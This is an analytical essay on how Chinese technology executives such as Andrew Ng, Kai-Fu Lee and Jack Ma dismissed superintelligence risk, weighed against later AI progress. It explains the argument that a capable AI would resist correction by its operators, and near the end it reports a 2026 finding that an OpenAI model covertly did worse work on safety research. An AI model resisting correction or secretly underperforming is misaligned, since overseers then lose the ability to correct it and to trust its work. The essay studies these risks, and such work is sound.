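# How Chinese technology executives dismissed superintelligence risk before 2023

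## Superintelligence risk and how the idea reached Chinese readers

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Superintelligence risk is the possibility that such a system would act against human interests and nobody could stop it, which at worst could cause human extinction. For a long time only a small circle of English-language writers took much interest in this risk. Newspapers, publishers and celebrities took it up in the mid-2010s, in China as elsewhere. Between about 2014 and 2022, several of the best-known executives in Chinese technology responded in public. Most of them called the fear mistaken or premature, and some added that people should worry instead about jobs or about China falling behind. Whether those were good answers depends on both the original argument for the risk and the version that reached Chinese readers,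 which was often different.

### Why a capable machine might resist correction

In December 2014, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Californian research group, at the time, gave a short, plain version of the argument for superintelligence risk in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He worried that a machine making and carrying out plans in pursuit of almost any goal would use whatever it needed and wipe out humanity as a side effect. He rejected the film plot in which a machine wakes up and turns on its makers.

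He took two points from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist. The first is that human values are very hard to define precisely, so a machine's goal may not match them. The second is that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with any task.

Russell's second point does not require anyone to program a will to live into the system, though newcomers tend to think it does. Suppose a system plans well and its goal is to win an election, which is one of Muehlhauser's examples. Its operators could stop it from winning by deciding that they chose the wrong goal and rewriting it, so the system would plan for that as it would for any other obstacle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Muehlhauser's, made a related point when he said he would not swallow a pill that made him enjoy killing, because he does not now want people dead.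 He meant this as good news, since it suggests that a well-made AI would choose to stay well made, but the same reasoning suggests that a badly made AI would resist being corrected.

But why would competent engineers pick a bad goal? Yudkowsky's answer was that they may not know which goal they have picked. He retold a story about the US Army training a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without, then tried it on 100 new ones, and it got every one right. It failed when the Pentagon tested it on other pictures. The tank photographs came from cloudy days and the empty ones from sunny days, and the network had learned the weather. (Nobody has traced the story to a documented project, so it is better taken as an illustration than as evidence.)

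Yudkowsky imagined an AI that had learned to value smiling human faces. While it is weaker than its programmers, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it passes every test. Once it is much stronger, it might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiles. By then it may resist attempts to correct it, and if it is smarter than people, it will probably succeed.

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Lo quoted the passage in *Contemplating whether machine intelligence could render humankind redundant*, a 2015 column in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*. Yudkowsky compared the explosion with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear reaction dies away if k, the average number of new fissions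 that each fission sets off, is below 1. Enrico Fermi ran the reactor at k = 1.0006, and since two minutes held about 1,200 generations of neutrons, the intensity doubled every two minutes (1.0006 multiplied by itself 1,200 times is roughly 2). By analogy, an AI's self-improvement would grow if each improvement led to slightly more than one further improvement and die away if it led to slightly less than one, even if the AI's builders saw little difference between the two cases.

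Muehlhauser wrote that the case for taking superintelligence risk seriously does not assume that human-level AI is near or that progress is exponential. He and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. He wanted safety work to start early because it would probably take several decades of research and coordination. He also acknowledged that the most-cited AI scientists who answered a survey gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8 per cent, against 40 per cent for an outcome that was good on balance.

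Superintelligence risk differs from other AI harms because it involves people losing the ability to put things right. When a factory replaces its workers with machines, or a fraudster clones a voice, the technology does what its user wants. A biased hiring program may do something its owners did not intend, but they can withdraw it once somebody notices. In all of these cases, some person or institution can still correct the problem, even if nobody does.

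### The Chinese words for it

Popular writing in Chinese usually sorts AI into three steps: weak AI (弱人工智能), which handles single tasks; strong AI (强人工智能), which is at human level; and super AI (超人工智能), which is above it. *The Path to Superintelligent AI* (2025) summarises the American blogger Tim Urban's English version, which labels the same steps narrow, general and superintelligence. English speakers usually call the middle step artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

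"Strong AI" has more than one meaning. In English-language philosophy it is an older term for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, and some Chinese authors kept that sense. In *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How will strong AI change the world"), Zhai Zhenming and Peng Xiaoyun (2016) used it to mean a being with its own consciousness, to which people would owe equal rights. Others meant only a machine that matches or beats human performance. An executive who says that strong AI is impossible may therefore be talking about consciousness, which Muehlhauser's argument does not require. A Chinese essay of the time, *人工智能的五大派* (2015) ("The five schools of AI"), complained that people used even the term "artificial intelligence" in such different senses that they misunderstood each other in many arguments about it.

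The term "singularity" (奇点) comes from mathematics and physics. In *预言一种“深刻的变化”*, a review of Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Yin Chuanhong (2015) explained it with the function y = 1/x, whose value shoots up as x approaches zero, and then with the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil, an American inventor, made the word famous with this book, in which he dated the singularity to 2045 and predicted that people would merge with their machines and stop dying. Chinese critics of the singularity did not always notice that someone could reject this whole hopeful forecast, including the date and the immortality, without answering the argument about badly chosen goals.

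The usual Chinese label for the view that AI endangers humanity is "AI threat theory" (人工智能威胁论), a loaded phrase that people often use when they are about to reject the view. It was probably modeled on "China threat theory" (中国威胁论), which Chinese officials had long used for foreign fears they considered baseless.

### Books, an essay and a board game

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* was the first of the big books to reach Chinese readers. China Machine Press published it in a translation by Li Qingcheng, Dong Zhenhua and Tian Yuan. Zhai and Peng date the edition to 1 October 2011, whereas Yin gives March 2013. The earlier date must be right, because a reader announced the Chinese edition on the book's page on Douban, a Chinese review site, on 6 October 2011. The 2013 date may belong to a reissue. The Chinese cover carried the line about computers overtaking people in 2045, so anyone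 who knew the subject only from seeing the book in a shop knew it as a prediction with a date.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in English in 2014, and CITIC Press, part of a state-owned conglomerate, published a Chinese edition in 2015. Bostrom compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. He wrote that humanity's one advantage is that it makes the first move.

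The Chinese translation of Yudkowsky's paper is harder to date. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote the English text for an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. The Chinese version, *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素*, is a complete translation of an August 2006 draft and includes the examples of the tanks, the smiles and the reactor. It has no translator's name or date. Its heading uses the name that Yudkowsky's institute dropped in 2013, but a translator could have copied that name from the original in any year. The full argument was therefore available in Chinese at some point, but there is no sign that many people read it.

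What many people did read was a blog post. Urban (2015), in *The AI Revolution*, published the first of two parts on 22 January. The second had the title "Our Immortality or Extinction", and Melody Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, a notice for the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with such risks, called the pair a perfect primer for the layperson. By February there was a Chinese version going round on WeChat, China's largest messaging app, under a title that translates as "AI reaches the singularity: the strongest argument, in three parts". (Urban had written two.)

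This account comes from William Wang's 奇点理论 ("Singularity theory", 2015), which he wrote to rebut the essay while he was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. He gave no readership figures, but a specialist does not usually write a rebuttal for his colleagues four months after a blog post appeared unless they keep hearing about it. Wang quoted the Chinese text as concluding that the birth of a super AI would be like an all-powerful god coming down to earth, and that we would have to hope for a kind one.

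Well-known figures helped spread the idea. Elon Musk had recommended Bostrom's book in 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race, and Bill Gates counted himself among the concerned, according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. In March 2015 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, questioned Musk and Gates on the subject at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the island of Hainan. Earlier that year Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers had signed a drier open letter asking for research into keeping AI beneficial. Its Chinese version, the Future of Life Institute's *迈向强大和有益人工智能的优先考量研究方案* (2017), is dated 15 May 2017. If it first appeared then, the letter took more than two years to be published in Chinese, compared with about a month for Urban's description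 of a godlike AI.

Newspapers were covering the subject by spring 2015. Liu Liyuan (2015), in *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will intelligent robots surpass humans?"), first published in Shanghai's *Wenhui Bao* on 17 April, divided the worries into three layers. One was misuse and technical faults. Another was that people would hand over so many decisions that their lives lost meaning. The worst was that AI would go bad and, driven by its own consciousness, harm people as in *The Terminator*. The list omits Muehlhauser's central concern, that a machine could harm people without malice, as a side effect of its task.

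Liu did quote Jiang Xiaoyuan at length. Jiang, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, took the danger seriously. He said that forecasts for the step from strong to super AI ranged from two to thirty years, and that if people lost control at all, they would start to lose it at the strong stage. He also remarked that rebellious machines would surely agree never to pass the Turing test, which checks whether a computer can be mistaken for a person, to avoid putting people on their guard.

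In October 2015, AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui at Go, a board game that began in China. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one. *弱人工智能+”时代来了* (2016) ("The age of 'weak AI plus' is here"), in a Chinese science magazine, credits the two matches with reviving the argument about AI. The article focused mostly on industry. It reported that government departments were hurrying to draft a three-year plan for AI, and it included an interview with Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, under a heading that said the singularity had not yet come.

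Zhai and Peng also classed AlphaGo as weak AI, a tool whose failure would be like that of an aircraft or a dam. In May 2016 China Daily reported that CITIC had published another book on the singularity, by the British researcher Murray Shanahan, and that China's technology industry was hotly discussing such ideas.

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, three games to nil in Wuzhen, near Shanghai. A few weeks earlier Hawking had told a Beijing conference by video that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, according to the transcript in 知识分子's *霍金最新演讲* (2017). The AlphaGo matches made it harder to persuade a Chinese audience that machines would remain unintelligent for the foreseeable future, but they did not show that a machine could escape human control, since the program could only play Go.

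### Where people argued, and who answered

Much of the argument took place on three online services. On WeChat, people and organisations use public accounts to send articles to subscribers, who pass them on to friends and group chats. Some accounts are run by companies and others by scientists. In July 2014, the biologists Rao Yi and Lu Bai and the sociologist Xie Yu started *Mr Science* (赛先生), the account that published the essay about chickens and ducks. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) reports that the largest AI accounts now have millions of followers each. WeChat's public read counter stops at "100,000+", so it is hard to tell how widely a very popular article was read.

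Weibo is a microblogging service, similar to Twitter, where celebrities and executives post to very large followings. Zhihu is a question-and-answer site used by many students and technology workers. Its answers can be as long as an essay, and readers vote them up or down.

The executives who matter most here are five men, all of whom made money from AI or hoped to.

Kai-Fu Lee, a speech-recognition researcher who had run Google's business in China, headed the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, which put money into Chinese AI start-ups. He also wrote bestsellers and had tens of millions of followers on Weibo. (His own model company, 01.AI, which Fortune (2024) described as nearing profitability, came after the period in question.)

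Robin Li co-founded Baidu, China's dominant search engine, and staked its future on AI as chief executive. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, was Baidu's chief scientist from 2014 to 2017 and built up its research labs. Zhang Yaqin came to Baidu from Microsoft in 2014 and was its president until 2019, when the company was spending heavily on self-driving cars and cloud computing.

Jack Ma founded the online retailer Alibaba and chaired it until 2019. Alibaba used AI throughout its shopping and payment services and sold computing power to other firms, but Ma was a former English teacher and claimed no technical expertise.

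The executives' commercial stake is a reason to examine their premises rather than trust their conclusion, but it does not make them wrong. Wang and Deng, neither of whom ran a technology company, also said in those years that the alarm was premature.

### Four ways to dismiss a risk

The executives' replies fall into four kinds, and a single speech can contain several of them. The examples in the table are invented.

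| Kind | What the speaker holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | The feared thing cannot happen | "A program can never have aims that its programmer did not give it." |
| Postponement | It may happen, but too far off to deserve attention now | "Let our great-grandchildren hold this conference." |
| Substitution | Another problem is the real one | "Ask the truck drivers what they are afraid of." |
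| Reassurance | People will keep control, however capable machines become | "The cleverer the horse, the better we shall make the reins." |

Denying the risk contradicts the claim that it exists, so a person who denies it and turns out to be wrong about the machines has no other argument left.

Substitution, which puts a threat such as unemployment ahead of superintelligence, is a claim about priorities. Showing that superintelligence is possible does not refute it, because the risk may be small, or nobody may yet be able to do anything useful about it, while truck drivers could be out of work in five years. Substitution can also be wrong even if the risk is imaginary, since the jobs may turn out to be safe. Evidence that jobs are disappearing does not support denial, the claim that the superintelligence risk is unreal. People confuse substitution with denial because of the word "real". A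 speaker who says that the real threat is unemployment may mean only that it is more urgent, but many listeners will conclude that the other threat is unreal.

Some speakers accept that superintelligence is possible but say it is too far away to prepare for now. This argument requires estimates of both how far away superintelligence is and how long the preparations would take, but speakers usually give only the first. If superintelligence were sixty years away and the safety research took forty, the research could wait at most twenty years. For this reason, Muehlhauser wanted to start at once, even though he thought human-level AI was further away than most of his colleagues in the field did.

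People who offer reassurance about superintelligence accept that a system might become extremely capable, but predict that somebody will keep control of it. That is a forecast about people at least as much as about machines. The natural response is to ask who will keep control and how, because without an answer the forecast rests only on confidence.

Zhai and Peng made an argument that falls outside the four kinds. They argued that if conscious machines ever arrived, people should regard them as their descendants, born by a new method of reproduction. If these descendants rose up and conquered their elders, it would in their view be another conquest like the many in history, not the end of humanity. None of the five executives based his case on this argument.

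## The claim that superintelligence is too distant and has no engineering route

Andrew Ng and Kai-Fu Lee both said that superintelligence was too far off to worry about, and Lee added that no engineer knew how to build it. Ng knew the technology better than almost anyone else in the debate. Before joining Baidu, he had helped create Google Brain, the project that showed in 2012 that computers could teach themselves to recognise cats in YouTube videos. Lee had written a doctoral thesis on speech recognition in the 1980s. Neither man denied the risk outright, though Lee at times came close.

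### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Ng had developed most of his argument by early February 2015. In *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, Garling (2015) asked him whether he saw AI as a potential threat. Ng replied that fears of "evil killer robots" were overblown, because software could become more intelligent without becoming sentient. He wanted leaders to discuss AI's effect on truck drivers instead.

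Ng compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars a few weeks later. The earliest known use of the comparison is in an interview with the American news site Fusion, which Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) reposted on 27 February and which survives online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In hundreds of years people might have settled the planet and be dying of its pollution, but nobody could usefully do anything about it now. An evil AI might likewise appear in hundreds or thousands of years, and he did not know how to "productively work on that". His point about productive work is harder to answer than his point about distance, but easy to miss because the joke is about distance.

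Ng also had a technical reason. Translation programs had processed nearly every text available in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and they still translated worse than people did. He concluded that people must learn by a very different method, which nobody had yet found. When the interviewer asked whether he expected sentient AI in forty years, he did not answer yes or no.

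*Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world* (Harris, 2015), published in Fortune on 23 September, contains the fullest version of this claim. Ng said that almost all the money in AI came from supervised learning, in which a system sees many pairs of an input X and an output Y, such as an email and the label "spam", and learns to predict Y for a new X. He thought this a very narrow way to learn. People also learn by simply looking at the world, and computers had only rudimentary methods for this, known as unsupervised learning. He said this was one reason the talk of killer robots and superintelligence was overblown. He guessed that the fear had just passed its peak, but added that he might be wrong.

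Fortune China ran the interview in Chinese on 28 February 2016, with the English alongside. The American introduction had called worries about an AI apocalypse "probably overblown", but the Chinese one dropped the "probably" and called them unrealistic (不实际的). Another slip weakened the dismissal by making the computer's methods of unsupervised learning sound rather impressive. Ng had called them "incredibly rudimentary", but the translators wrote something closer to "astonishing basic algorithms". They kept his admission that he might be wrong.

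Mars does not appear in either language in that interview, which gave Fortune China's readers the argument about supervised learning. Ng used the Mars comparison in English, mostly for American audiences. In a Quora answer that HuffPost reprinted as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he repeated it and added that people had not even landed on the planet yet. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he used it again on a San Francisco stage on 9 March 2016, the week of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. It is unclear how widely the comparison circulated in Chinese.

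### A panel at Boao

Ng's colleague Zhang Yaqin, Baidu's president, seems not to have made the same case when he spoke on a six-person panel on AI at the Boao Forum on 25 March 2017. According to the session summary, the Boao Forum for Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Zhang talked about research. He expected breakthroughs from combining digital with biological intelligence, and he thought machine learning was moving both towards bigger models and towards simpler ones that needed less data. None of these remarks dismisses superintelligence, and the one about bigger models was a good forecast.

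Wang Xiaochuan, who ran the search company Sogou, said much more bluntly that it was "absolutely impossible in today's society" for AI to replace humankind. He said that people were stupid but machines were more stupid. By his account, researchers had tried to give machines rules to follow in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, and had failed both times. The third attempt, from about 2000, gave machines large amounts of data and had them learn what people do repeatedly. Lu Bai, the biologist who helped start *Mr Science*, also answered "absolutely not", because he thought machines lacked emotion and higher cognition.

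Some of the other scientists on the panel were less sure. The Stanford physicist Shoucheng Zhang said machine learning would surely reach human-level recognition in time, and Ben Goertzel of Hanson Robotics said AI was already moving from narrow to general systems. Yet the list of key points that opens the summary includes the flat claim that AI replaces people only in science fiction films. Anyone who read only that list would have thought the panel agreed. "Replacing people" may mean taking their jobs, taking their place as a species, or doing everything they can do. Wang also limited his claim considerably by saying "today", since few people thought the machines of 2017 could do any of these.

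### Lee and the missing engineering

Lee made the argument more forcefully in 2017. That summer, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg quarrelled in public about AI, and newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots after they invented a language. (Facebook's researchers said the bots were merely using English badly.) Days after the quarrel, Lee's firm Sinovation Ventures published a Chinese article on its site whose introduction quoted him. Citing his 37 years of research, development and investment in AI, he said that sensational talk of "superintelligence" and "exterminating humanity" had no practical engineering basis at all. He added that too much worry would make the public overlook AI's opportunities and its more urgent problems, which he compared to picking up a sesame seed and dropping the watermelon.

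Lee's article, written for the American site Quartz, was about household robots. He called it nonsense to think that humanoid robots would soon enter ordinary homes. He expected steady progress in speech recognition, vision, translation and conversation on limited subjects. But he wrote that for decades to come, machines would be unable to reason with common sense, create or plan independently, and would have no self-awareness, emotions or human desires. He argued that no known technique could produce an all-knowing, all-powerful AI, and that the technology for one would not appear for decades, if ever.

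In March 2018, Lee explained in *We Are Here To Create* why he expected such a long wait (Lee, 2018). He described the AI of the time as an optimiser that learned to do one thing extremely well from a lot of data in one domain. He argued that people mistook the growing number of applications for an explosion of inventions, when the applications all drew on deep learning, the only breakthrough of its kind since 1957. In his view, nobody could count on another the following year, and the singularity had "absolutely no engineering reality" behind it. He supposed that anything was possible in a hundred or a thousand years, including a general machine.

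That September, Lee published his book *AI Superpowers* and a Wall Street Journal essay, *The Human Promise of the AI Revolution*, which Sinovation also issued in Chinese. In the essay, he wrote that AGI needed a series of fundamental breakthroughs, each of which would take decades or even a century, and that AI could not choose its own goals or think creatively. A year later, at a government-backed forum in Beijing, he said that the easy gains from pure AI technology were over and that the money would now come from putting AI into traditional industries (Sinovation Ventures, 2019).

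By 2020 he was less definite. In *The Art of AI*, an interview with Project Syndicate, he still said there were no known algorithms for AGI and no "clear engineering route" to it. He said AI still lacked multi-domain learning, domain-independent learning, language understanding, common sense, planning, and the ability to learn from a few examples. But he could not rule out that scientists would make these breakthroughs. He had once mentioned a thousand years, but now he put AGI "many decades away".

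His next book, *AI 2041*, came out in 2021. In *Read an Excerpt From Kai-Fu Lee’s New Book, 'AI 2041'*, published by Time, Lee (2021) observed that people often underestimate what technology will do over the long run. Between 2017 and 2021 he changed his timeline a good deal, but he hardly changed his list of the abilities AI lacked. In Next Big Idea Club's *AI 2041*, he wrote that creativity, common sense and love still required new breakthroughs and that AI would not make people obsolete. At the Computer History Museum in October 2021, he said that AI is not strategic or creative and cannot love.

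### Four premises

Put together, Ng and Lee argued roughly as follows.

1. Today's AI systems only optimise narrow tasks.
2. No known method leads from those systems to general intelligence.
3. Without a known method, the danger is remote.
4. Worry about remote dangers has a cost now.

Ng and Lee concluded that people should not spend effort on superintelligence yet. That conclusion also depends on the premise that nothing useful can be done yet, which Ng sometimes stated and Lee mostly left out.

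The claim about narrow systems was fair when they made it. Scientists with no company to promote said much the same, including William Wang in 2015. The Tsinghua computer scientist Deng Zhidong, whom Zhu Yehua quoted in *Science & Technology Review* in July 2017, pointed out that AlphaGo's victories depended on data from tens of millions of games. But Ng may have underestimated how much a system can learn by predicting an output Y from an input X. If X is the opening of a text and Y is the next word, nobody needs to label the data, because the next word is already in the text. A system that predicts it well enough has to learn grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. Large language models first learn this way. Ng had already written in his Quora answer that learning without labels excited him because there was so much more data for it, and that nobody could predict when the breakthrough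 would come.

Lee's claim that no known method led further is hard to reconcile with his own history of the field. In *We Are Here To Create*, he described working at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s across the corridor from Geoffrey Hinton, who was already building neural networks. The networks disappointed people for two decades. Lee later said that most of the technology had already existed and had lacked only data and computing power. Ng made the same point to Fortune by comparing AI to a rocket, with computing power as the engine and data as the fuel, and he said the engines were getting bigger. If more data and computing power had already made a failed method succeed, somebody should have asked what the next hundredfold increase would do.

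Researchers at Google published the design of the transformer, the network that today's language models are built on, in June 2017, a few weeks before Sinovation posted Lee's article. Lee could reply that the transformer and the training methods that followed it were the new breakthroughs he had said AGI would need. In that case, breakthroughs come every few years, and he was wrong to expect decades or centuries between them. If they were not breakthroughs, existing methods went much further than he had said they would.

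The inference from "no known method" to "remote" is the weakest step in the argument, because without a known method nobody knows how long the work will take. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms moonshine. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day, and Enrico Fermi's reactor ran nine years later. This example should not be given too much weight, since physicists have known in outline how fusion power works for some seventy years and still have not built a fusion power station.

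Lee's count of breakthroughs is also weak evidence. If breakthroughs arrive at random, at a steady average rate, then one in sixty years is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with an average gap of anything from about 11 years to about 2,400. If AGI needed three more, the average wait would be somewhere between 32 years and 7,000. This supports Lee's claim that nobody can predict a breakthrough next year, but it gives him no grounds for predicting that there will be none for decades.

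Yudkowsky's paper on global risk similarly argued that AI had a bad reputation because researchers kept promising more than they delivered. Most people concluded that AI was hard. Yudkowsky agreed, but noted that making a star out of hydrogen is also hard, and astronomers avoided a bad reputation because they never promised to make one. He attributed the broken promises to people overestimating how well they understood AI. Someone who is sure that superintelligence is centuries away may also be overestimating their understanding.

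Stuart Russell answered Ng by name in an October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Like Muehlhauser, he objected that preparations take time. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because nobody could know beforehand how long it would take. He also thought the Mars comparison was unfair, because no one was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies were spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. A closer comparison, he suggested, would be a project to move the human race to Mars without asking what people would breathe there.

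Russell's reply addresses distance but does less to answer Ng's other point, that he did not know what to do. Engineers know what an asteroid is and could start building a rocket immediately, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what a superintelligent system would be made of, and much early research on controlling one might have applied to the wrong kind of machine. Research since then has had mixed results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute said in 2020 that its main research push of the previous few years had largely failed. But in June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour when nobody can write down the goal. They meant it as safety research, and OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT follow instructions. Productive work was therefore possible within about two years of Ng's remark, although he could not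 have been expected to know what it would be.

In his Quora answer, Ng said that fear of killer AI was already causing leaders to misallocate resources to "a phantom", but he gave no figures. The best-known sum of those years was the $10 million that Musk gave to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015. The research firm IDC put the world's AI revenues at $8 billion in 2016, according to Lynch (2017), so Musk's gift came to about an eighth of one per cent of a year's sales. If the fear did serious harm, it must have been by diverting attention. Lee made this point with his sesame seed and watermelon. *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a later letter by Ng in The Batch, argues that talk of extinction scares young people away from the field, which may well happen. Neglecting a risk can also do an industry great harm. Russell gave the example of nuclear power, where the world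 added about a tenth as much new capacity per year from 1991 to 2010 as it had just before Chernobyl.

### Lee's list in late 2026

Lee's predictions were specific enough to check. Nine years ago, he said machines would take decades to reason, create or plan independently.

His claim about creation has held up worst. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*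 (November 2026). No one had proved the hypothesis before, so the proof could not have come from spotting patterns in past successes.

Lee's word "independently" makes his claim partly defensible, because a person picked the problem and guided Claude for part of the work. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But most doctoral students get similar help with their theses, and examiners do not usually conclude from this that the student cannot create.

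Predictions about planning have held up nearly as badly. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), a Claude model chose the experiments in eight open-ended research tasks and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

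The abilities that Lee added in 2020 arrived even faster. That May, OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, whose title names one of the abilities he had said were missing. General-purpose models now work across many domains. OpenAI (November 2026), in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, reports lab evidence that proteins based on its model's designs bind to their targets. AFP (October 2026), in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, describes an engineer who used a model of the same family to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Common sense is harder to assess because nobody has agreed on what would count as having it. Lee's 2019 remark about pure AI technology was also a poor forecast, since new models set off the boom that followed.

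He was right that humanoid robots would not move into ordinary homes in any numbers in the years after he wrote, and speech recognition and translation improved much as he expected. His claim that machines would have no feelings or self-awareness remains open. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs are not conscious, according to *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, October 2026). The argument for superintelligence risk does not require consciousness, so this disagreement makes little difference to it.

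No one has yet built a superintelligence. Anthropic (November 2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its best model scored 49.1 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept a change. Lee may still be right that the last stretch is long. But Digg (November 2026) reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* that Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, now puts the chance of a minimal form of AGI before 2028 at 65 per cent. That is one man's guess, and he has a stake in it, but it would have been hard to find anyone in his position making it in 2017. Very little evidence now supports Ng's "hundreds of years".

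Lee has since moved the line between what AI can and cannot do, but he keeps placing it at whatever AI has not yet done, so it predicts little about what AI will be able to do. In a talk reported by Peking University BiMBA, he said that AI outperforms people at the work of the "left brain" but has no "right brain", and that no AI could have come up with the iPhone, reusable rockets or ChatGPT. According to AiNews' *Kai-Fu Lee Says 2026 Will Be the Year of AI Agents*, his working definition of AGI is doing 90 per cent of tasks better than 90 per cent of people, and he worries more about misuse than about self-aware machines.

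In 2015 Ng put the problem centuries away and told Fusion that he saw no path by which the software he and his colleagues wrote could turn evil. OpenAI found in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was labelled as safety research and about 16 per cent when similar work was labelled as research on making AI more capable. "Evil" is still the wrong word for this behaviour, but it is a small case of a machine not doing what its makers asked. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

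Andrew Ng has not changed his mind. He told the US Senate that fears of catastrophe were "vastly overhyped", in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. But he now relies less on the argument that superintelligence is distant. In an August 2026 podcast, according to a Chinese summary on NetEase, he called the panic manufactured. Comparing AI to aircraft, he said that nobody will ever control it perfectly, but engineers can make it controllable enough to be safe.

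## The claim that people will always stay wiser than machines

Ng and Lee mostly argued that superintelligence was far away, but Jack Ma, Alibaba's chairman, said it could never exist. On 29 August 2019, he told Elon Musk onstage in Shanghai that people could not make anything smarter than themselves and that machines would never control them. Fortune had earlier quoted him predicting that "humans will win" against machines, although he also thought technology might set off a third world war (Segarra, 2017).

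### Forty-five minutes in Shanghai

The conversation was part of the opening of the second World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which TechNode (2019) described as government-led. The first year's conference drew 200,000 people, according to Xinhua's *Jack Ma comments on AI era in a dialogue with Elon Musk* (2019). The two men spoke in English for about 45 minutes to a packed hall and took some prepared questions from Chinese internet users, according to *AI face-off* (Dai, 2019). Musk was building a car factory in the city while Donald Trump was telling American companies to leave China. Ma was less than two weeks from giving up his chairmanship, according to *Jack Ma, Elon Musk Debate on Humanity's Future Amid Robots* (Wang, 2019).

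The fullest record is the transcript that Boreham and Ding, in *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans*, published on the Shanghai news site SHINE. Musk began by saying that AI would be much smarter than the smartest human, and that people might understand it about as well as chimpanzees understand people. He was not sure what to do about this, but he hoped the machines would be nice. His practical suggestion was Neuralink, his own company, which was developing brain implants that might let people go along for the ride. Otherwise computers would lose patience with human speech, which would be to them "like talking to a tree". (Taipei Times (2019) called this an unabashed plug.)

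Ma replied that he was not a tech guy. He thought AI would help people understand themselves, and he said that 99.99 per cent of human predictions about the future had been wrong. "Including that one?" Musk asked. Ma said that people who worried about AI had "college smartness", while street-smart "people like us" were never scared of it and thought it great fun. The "us" seemed to include Musk, who answered, "I dunno man, it's like famous last words," an English joke about confident remarks that people make just before disaster. To support his point, Musk cited video games, which had gone in forty or fifty years from two rectangles and a square to realistic worlds with millions of players.

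Jack Ma told Elon Musk that it was impossible for machines to control people because, "according to the science", humans could never create another animal smarter than themselves. Musk said he very much disagreed. When Ma asked for an example of something people had made that was smarter than they were, Musk gave him chess and Go. The computer Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Musk said a phone could now do the same. He compared playing Go against a machine to fighting Zeus. He said computers would soon be far ahead of people in every way, "guaranteed", unless civilisation ended first.

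Ma said that computers might be clever but people were much smarter, and that he had never seen a computer invent a human being. Musk then asked him to name something that people did better. Ma answered that people would create tools even cleverer than computers, which supported Musk's argument more than his own.

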